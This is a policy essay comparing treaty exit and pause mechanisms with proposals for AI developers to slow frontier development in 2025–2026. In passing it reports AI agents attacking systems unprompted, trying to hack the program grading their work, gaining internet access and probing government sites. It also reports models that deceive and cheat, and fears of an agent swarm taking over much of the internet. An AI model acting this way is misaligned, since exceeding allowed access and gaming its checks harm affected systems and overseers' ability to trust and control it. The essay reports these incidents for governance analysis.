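A treaty can also let a member break a rule temporarily without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such an escape clause works only if using it carries a moderate penalty. Suppose a government gains 5 from breaking a limit in a normal year and 40 in a rare year of intense domestic pressure, but would lose 30 if the whole agreement ended. If the penalty is 3, the government will use the clause every year. If the penalty is 60, it will abandon the agreement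 in the first high-pressure year. If the penalty is 20, it will use the clause only in high-pressure years and then return to compliance.

Helfer reports that, in practice, governments used the main escape clause in world trade rules 150 times between 1950 and 1994 but gradually stopped paying the compensation meant to discourage overuse. Trade negotiators replaced the compensation with specific conditions that other countries could challenge before a tribunal, but AI rivals have no such tribunal.

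### Four older agreements and how they ended

Arms control and trade offer several designs to compare:

| Agreement | Way out | Trigger | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | Escalator clause | Shipbuilding by an outsider | A statement of the increase and the reasons | Britain used it in 1936, and the treaty ran to its planned end |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nothing in writing | None | None required | The Soviet Union resumed within two days of announcing it |
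| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Withdrawal clause | "Extraordinary events" that threaten a member's supreme interests | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Snapback of UN sanctions | A complaint of serious non-performance | 30 days | Sanctions returned in September 2025 |
| US and Chinese trade suspensions, 2025 | Expiry | The end date, unless the governments extend | One year, then two months | Both governments extended to January 2027 |

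The 1930 London Naval Treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. The treaty's escalator clause therefore let any of the three limited countries exceed a limit if shipbuilding by a country outside the limits threatened its security. The country using the clause had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add a proportionate amount. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

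The clause made the treaty more flexible, but it could not keep a member that no longer wanted limits from leaving. Japan walked out of the talks on a replacement treaty in January 1936. Two years later, when Japan would not reveal whether it was building giant battleships, Britain, France and the United States used a similar clause in the new treaty to raise the limit on battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

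Leading AI developers' safety policies similarly allow them to relax safeguards if a competitor does. An escalator clause reassures members of an agreement that an outsider won't overtake them. In AI, though, it could also lower every developer's safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

The nuclear test moratorium had no written text. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce it first. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July and kept to it despite the objections of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in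 about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. That spring, President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections, and that a free country could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen. The moratorium had brought almost three years with very few nuclear tests, without a treaty. But it favoured whichever side was better at preparing to restart in secret, which helps to explain why Kennedy's 1963 suspension covered only tests that other countries could detect.

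The ABM Treaty was much harder to leave without warning. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and a withdrawing member had to give six months' notice and explain why. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. President Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two countries signed a new treaty cutting long-range warheads in May 2002, a few weeks before the withdrawal took effect.

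The notice period in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked partly because missile defences take years to build. The first American interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004, more than two years after the treaty ended, so Russia was in no danger of suddenly becoming defenceless. The American withdrawal may have done more damage later. When Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to it.

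Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran sent about 98% of its enriched uranium abroad and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage. The time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, the UN lifted sanctions. The negotiators designed the deal so that Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

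The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The offer failed, and sanctions returned a month after the trigger. Their power to trigger the snapback would have expired on 18 October, so they could not keep waiting to see whether Iran changed course.

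The snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran, as its designers intended, but not the limits on Iran's nuclear program. Iran had taken its centrifuges out of storage years earlier, and the time it needed to produce material for a bomb had fallen to weeks or less. Export controls on AI chips could snap back in the same way if a country broke a training limit, but the country would keep the chips it had already bought.

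### The trade truce of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the United States introduced its affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, each government suspended its measures for a year. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the two suspensions as a direct exchange, according to Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions.

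Neither government repealed its controls. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the affiliates rule would return automatically when the suspension ended. Both governments therefore kept their leverage and could back down without admitting that the controls had been wrong. The arrangement was also loose. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* noted that there was no official joint text and that it was unclear what would happen to controls China had announced in April 2025.

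On 23 September 2026, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports him saying that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products. China published its own extension on 9 November, one day before the deadline. It again postponed a 24% tariff on American goods but kept a 10% tariff in place, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) confirms that Washington also extended its suspension of the affiliates rule.

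The truce shows that two rivals can suspend measures against each other for more than a year despite complaints about compliance. It had advantages that a limit on AI training would lack. Each government could verify the other's suspension by reading an official notice, and its exporters would soon find out if licences stopped arriving. Neither had to worry that the other would gain a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime. The two-month extension suggests a weakness of short terms, because the governments had to start preparing for the next deadline almost as soon as they had met the last.

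### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence. Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people continued to use existing models.

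The main limits apply to the number of floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance approval, permitted methods only, American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

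The upper limit is about a third of the computing power DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. New models would therefore have to be smaller than some that already existed. But the agreement would not destroy any chips or models, so it would halt the build-up more than reverse it.

To begin verification, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move the smaller clusters into sites that inspectors could monitor. Governments would look for hidden clusters using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and informants. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

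Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs far more communication between chips than running one does. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a site was following the rules, its chips would have to be switched off.

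The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. Anyone who reported a violation could seek asylum in another member country.

Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council had approved the inspection unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Iran deal's negotiators avoided this problem by making inaction trigger the penalty. A similar rule could let an inspection go ahead unless both governments objected.

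### Leaving the agreement and lifting its limits

The draft's withdrawal clause borrows the ABM Treaty's language about extraordinary events but doubles the notice period to twelve months. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

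After leaving, the country could still face attack if it appeared to be working towards superintelligence. The draft allows "protective actions" ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, though governments should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless there is no time. A government that attacked would have to state publicly which activity it objected to and what would make it stop attacking. This improves on covert sabotage because the target would know how to end the attack. But the draft also creates the commitment trap that Sagan described, because a coalition that has promised to stop any such project may feel bound to attack on weak evidence.

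By Helfer's reasoning, a withdrawal clause this severe offers very little insurance, because a member that regretted signing would have lost the chips it had when it joined and could not return to its old position. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think a single country that builds superintelligence could kill everyone. The terms may still make governments less willing to sign. They also apply only to a country that leaves openly, so a country that intended to race would do better to stay in the agreement and cheat. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

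They also consider stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each superpower shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Licences would give a government a way out that required no attack, because it could stop renewing them. But if both governments withheld their licences during a quarrel over trade or Taiwan, hospitals and banks that relied on AI could suffer.

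The conditions for resuming development are less precise than those for leaving. Scher and colleagues suggest several: a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved problems reliably for years, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under international monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The council would have to agree unanimously to amend the agreement, so either superpower could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

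This could discourage a government that supports a pause but fears it will never end. A fixed term that members had to renew, as in the trade truce, would address that fear, but a member might begin assembling staff and data months before the term expired. Separate limits, each with its own test, might be better. For example, the council could agree in advance to raise the training limit tenfold if independent researchers could reliably detect deception in models of the current size.

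### What it would cost, and who objects

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would have drawbacks. The world would give up some of the benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and technology companies and financial markets would suffer. Governments could misuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and note that American courts have never settled whether the government may automatically classify privately developed nuclear knowledge. They also concede that in 2025 neither superpower was worried enough to sign.

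In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, because the relationship between the two is uncertain and keeps changing. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

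The register of chips could frighten governments for the reason Coe and Vaynman identified. Members would have to report the location of each large cluster and update their reports every 90 days, which would give a rival a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at known sites, because other countries could disable them if a member broke the rules. Mazarr instead proposes that each side disperse and protect its AI systems so that neither is tempted to strike first.

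Countries outside the coalition also have grounds to object, because they could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment without special permission and could be attacked under rules they never accepted. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers dispute whether that right covers an attack on a project that might become dangerous later. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks, but the Indian or Brazilian government might object to a council whose first two members are also the leaders in AI.

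Supporters of racing would object that China could not be trusted to comply. The draft has a serious answer for large data centres but a weaker one for small teams working on new methods. Scher and colleagues admit that such work might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

### When work can restart in days

When a country withdraws from an agreement, the other members have enough time to respond if the notice period plus the time it needs to restart the suspended work is longer than the time they need to react. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia had six months' notice and about two more years before the first interceptor was in place. A country that cheats gives no notice, so the others have only the restart time and whatever warning their monitoring provides.

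The restart time for AI training can be very short. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of n H100s needs about 10⁹/n seconds to reach the draft's upper limit. The last column shows how long the same result would take if training methods kept improving threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Same capability after two years of better methods |
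|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.3 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 13 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 81 days |

With 100,000 chips, a developer could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the limit in about 12 days, though reaching the limit is not the same as building superintelligence. Under the draft, a member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, so the dispute procedure could use up much of that time. To stop such a run in time, inspectors would have to be on site already and able to cut the power.

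A country that can restart quickly can also accept a pause with less confidence in its rival, because it would lose less time if the rival cheated. Suppose a rival cheats for 60 days before anyone notices. A country that kept its chips and staff ready could restart within five days, and would have lost 65 days. If it had dismantled its data centres and needed a year to rebuild them, it would have lost 425 days.

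The same readiness makes the pause easier to break, because a false rumour could lead both sides to resume training within a week. One side can also be more ready than the other, as in 1961. An authoritarian government could order its engineers to wait, while American engineers might leave for other jobs. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain that produces them, which might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI and they think inspectors could monitor the chips instead.

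### When methods keep improving during a pause

A limit on computing weakens as researchers learn to do more with the same number of operations. If this efficiency triples each year, a model trained at the draft's upper limit after five years would match one trained today with 243 times as much computing. To hold capabilities steady, the coalition would have to lower the limit over that period to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is inside the range the draft leaves unmonitored. After about two and a half years, a single chip could do what a cluster of 16 can do today.

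Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would have warning to tighten its limits if improvement were steady, but it might have none before a jump.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing. Even a partly effective restriction would be useful. If it slowed improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the gain over five years would fall from 243-fold to less than eightfold, and inspectors could still monitor the clusters that mattered. But the ban may be hardest to enforce where it matters most. A new training method may exist only in a few people's heads until someone tests it, which makes it harder for a government to track than chips in a warehouse.

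Existing models may complicate the ban further. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running them would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so the draft concentrates on preventing new training. Models have improved considerably since then. If a permitted model can do useful AI research, inspectors would have to check both what its users ask it to do and whether anyone is training a successor. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more intrusive controls, and cite this as a reason not to delay an agreement.

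Better training methods also make the end of a pause more dangerous. Suppose two countries stop large training runs for two years while their researchers keep improving methods at the usual rate. When they restart, their chips can do in one month what would previously have taken nine. A country that started a month early would gain a much larger lead than before the pause, so each would have a strong reason to go first. They could reduce the danger by raising the limit on the size of training runs in small steps, on dates agreed in advance, with inspectors present at each step.

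## Whether competing AI developers can slow down together

AI developers can slow down without a treaty. Several promised years ago to step back under certain conditions, and in 2026 two of them briefly did. But each acted alone, and a developer that holds back alone can lose customers to competitors that don't.

### The exits companies wrote for themselves

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

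OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead looks like a good off-ramp, because a company that joins the winner isn't left vulnerable. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI, and the rival would have to want its help. Developers also keep their newest models private for a time, so two companies that had made such a promise could each believe they were ahead and didn't have to stop. The promise also didn't cover what OpenAI would do if it was in the lead.

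Later pledges appear in the companies' safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will use if it finds them. All three leading American developers made their restraint depend partly on their rivals:

| Company | Policy in early 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if it can't meet its own required safeguards, but perhaps lower them if a rival passes the same danger threshold without equivalent ones | In February 2026, separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
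| OpenAI | From April, perhaps adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | In September 2026, called for written safety documentation before frontier training runs continue |
| Google DeepMind | Adopting its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | In September 2025, added safety reviews before some large internal deployments |

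OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards only after it confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment, and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement matters most to competitors, because without it they would be relying on a promise that no longer held.

Anthropic made the largest change. In its first policy, in 2023, it committed to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that with a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone.

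Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the new condition some theoretical support. In the model, a leader can safely slow down until its rival catches up, but a follower that slows down does not reduce the danger. In a close race, however, there may be no company that qualifies as the leader. If three companies each see a 40% chance that they are ahead, none has to stop, even if all three think the danger is serious.

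### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

By September 2026, the leading companies were openly discussing a slowdown. Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to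 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers could spend an extra year or two learning why.

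His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, embedding evaluators in the company, immediately and without waiting for competitors. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), these evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Some government supervisors already work this way in banks. Anthropic's own safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing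 what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as a concession that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

For the third step, Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other.

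### How much time the American lead can buy

Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that lead, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. For example, if Chinese companies keep up their pace, a nine-month lead allows a total delay of at most nine months, whether the Americans stop completely for nine months or work at half speed for eighteen.

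Amodei puts the usual American lead at no more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. A slowdown by democracies alone could therefore gain about six to twelve months, but Amodei hopes for a year or two. Gaining the extra time would require slowing China too, which helps explain why he wants tighter export controls alongside international talks. Beijing may find it hard to accept both, since it would be negotiating over safety with a country that was restricting its access to chips.

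In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the American lead in months underestimates the American position. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI models take over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so more computing power increasingly means faster progress. If that is right, American companies could slow down now and still move faster later.

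Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including export controls breaking down and China deciding to pool its computing power when the United States can't. If five American developers shared their country's chips equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. An American slowdown might give China a reason to start such a project.

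### Who agreed and who objected

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three competing developers endorsed the essay within nine hours of its release. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman later said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too.

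None of these statements included a date or an amount. A company that planned to keep racing could have endorsed the essay too, so the endorsements gave competitors little evidence that the others would hold back. They did show that three chief executives thought they could publicly support a slowdown without ruining themselves. Before September, each might reasonably have feared that investors or customers would take such a statement as an admission of falling behind.

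Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales of the chips that developers use for training, though Huang has also disagreed with Amodei for some time about China and open-weight models.

David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the plan was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture," in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. This is a fair test of sincerity, but it is hard to pass because a company that slows down alone falls behind, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

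President Trump also pushed back, in a series of social media posts that week. In Parekh's summary, Washington called the idea a hoax. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with the president that winning is important. This opposition made the second step of Amodei's plan much harder, because he had said some forms of coordination would need government support.

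Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. His suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because an agreement that slows every developer by the same amount would keep the leading company in front. A follower would want something in return for agreeing, such as a limit that binds the leader first.

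### Five rules for Congress

On 30 November, eleven weeks after the first essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. He still rejected a complete halt, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Parekh summarises the five principles:

| Principle | What a developer would have to do |
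|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Admit outsiders with employee-like access |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
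| Pacing | Stop training or deployment at set levels of capability until safety and security have caught up |

The speed limit and the pacing rule would restrain progress most directly. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei considered slowing development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking new models that lack matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Under that approach, a developer that solves its safety problems quickly can move on, whereas a cap on computing power treats all developers the same, however careful they are.

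For the speed limit, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. How much this would slow a developer depends on how useful the new model is, because researchers can keep working with the old one. Suppose a new model would let them work twice as fast. In a 90-day wait they do work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so they lose 45 days. The same arithmetic gives these losses for other cases:

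| New model speeds up research by a factor of | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
| 2 | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 5 | 11 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

The delay grows as AI becomes better at research, which is when slowing down is most needed, but the competitive loss grows too. If developers trained three models a year that each doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set them back 135 days a year. A Chinese developer that was nine months behind and faced no such rule could catch up in about two years.

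The rule would also encourage the salami-slicing that Delaney described, since each model in a series might fall short of "significantly more capable." Evaluators would have to judge the whole series. They would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, even though the same experiment can serve both.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

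The two proposals overlap but restrict different things. Amodei's speed limit would apply to each new generation of models, however far it was from superintelligence, while OpenAI's limits would restrict how far AI gets ahead of people. Rivals could endorse both and still disagree about whether a particular training run should stop. They would need a common measure of capability. Amodei praised OpenAI for proposing one based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

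### What the companies did

Both companies did more than publish essays. These are the main steps they took between August and November 2026:

| Company | Step | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks from 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its strongest models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained internet access |
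| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A later model came out in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic | Postponed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | More time for security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Kept each new frontier model out of capability research | First 14 days after training | A first step towards a speed limit |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. It usually follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

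OpenAI explained its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Besides the Hugging Face incident, the company cited early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

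Developers can't respond to a competitor's pause if they don't know about it, and OpenAI may have stopped training its strongest models in September 2026 about five days before the public knew. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) placed the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gave the starting date as 20 September.

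The pauses did show that a frontier developer can stop and restart within days, which meets the first condition for an off-ramp, the physical ability to stop. OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would then stop unless the developer could justify continuing it.

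Other facts weaken the pauses as evidence of restraint. Each followed an incident or a worrying test result, so OpenAI may have needed to stop to repair its own systems. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because existing customers were using so much of the Astra model. A company with such a shortage can use the chips left idle by a pause in training to serve customers. This makes the off-ramp easier to take, but a rival learns less from seeing the company take it.

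OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision a test of governance more than a setback. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision seems to have delayed its next major release by only a month or two.

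Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that screen requests for misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves would take longer to reverse than a delay, which a company can end in a day, because Anthropic would have to rebuild a research team.

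Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure AI companies face from investors and competitors. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it. The difference between 14 and 60 days shows roughly how much longer he would make the wait if competitors had to do the same.

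Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning of the announcement, according to Parekh. The company had listed them in November at $83, and they had fallen below that price the week before the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a newly listed company, but it counts against the idea that markets will always force a developer to keep racing. Shareholders may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or have welcomed a company that seemed less likely to cause a disaster.

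Anthropic's critics among AI safety advocates wanted the company to do much more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from a community that was once the company's closest ally. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks Amodei's theory of a "race to the top," in which a company at the frontier adopts good practices and competitors copy them. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the whole field and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one. Mowshowitz concludes that racing for the lead is not worthwhile if the safety practices it spreads are inadequate.

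The companies also held back at different times. OpenAI had finished both its pauses by 1 October, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining in November. Google made no comparable announcement that autumn. Constantin points out that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If developers take turns pausing, each loses a few weeks while others keep advancing the frontier.

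### What evaluators found inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's progress using internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically speeding up research, although it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

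Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in September, yet the company was progressing unusually fast in October. This doesn't prove hypocrisy, because Anthropic announced its delay and 14-day wait only at the end of November. But even if a six-week delay stopped all progress while it lasted, a company improving at twice its old rate would still average nearly 1.8 times the old rate over a year.

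METR's work is also the best evidence so far on whether outside evaluators can make restraint believable. METR, which had access to internal data, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, the point that mattered most to Anthropic's rivals. By late November, Anthropic had embedded METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson.

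Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control, where an inspection thorough enough to be convincing may reveal too much. A competitor reading METR's report has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it. That could work if the same evaluators examined every developer, because each company would have seen how carefully the evaluators worked.

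Evaluators can also report whether a developer is keeping a promise only if the developer has made one. METR could measure how fast Anthropic was moving, but it had no agreed speed to compare that measurement with.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

In the United States, competition law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may delay its own model for any reason, but if two developers agree to delay theirs, customers could argue that they have conspired to keep better products off the market.

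Good intentions may not protect developers who agree to slow down from antitrust law. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a profession could not decide otherwise for itself.

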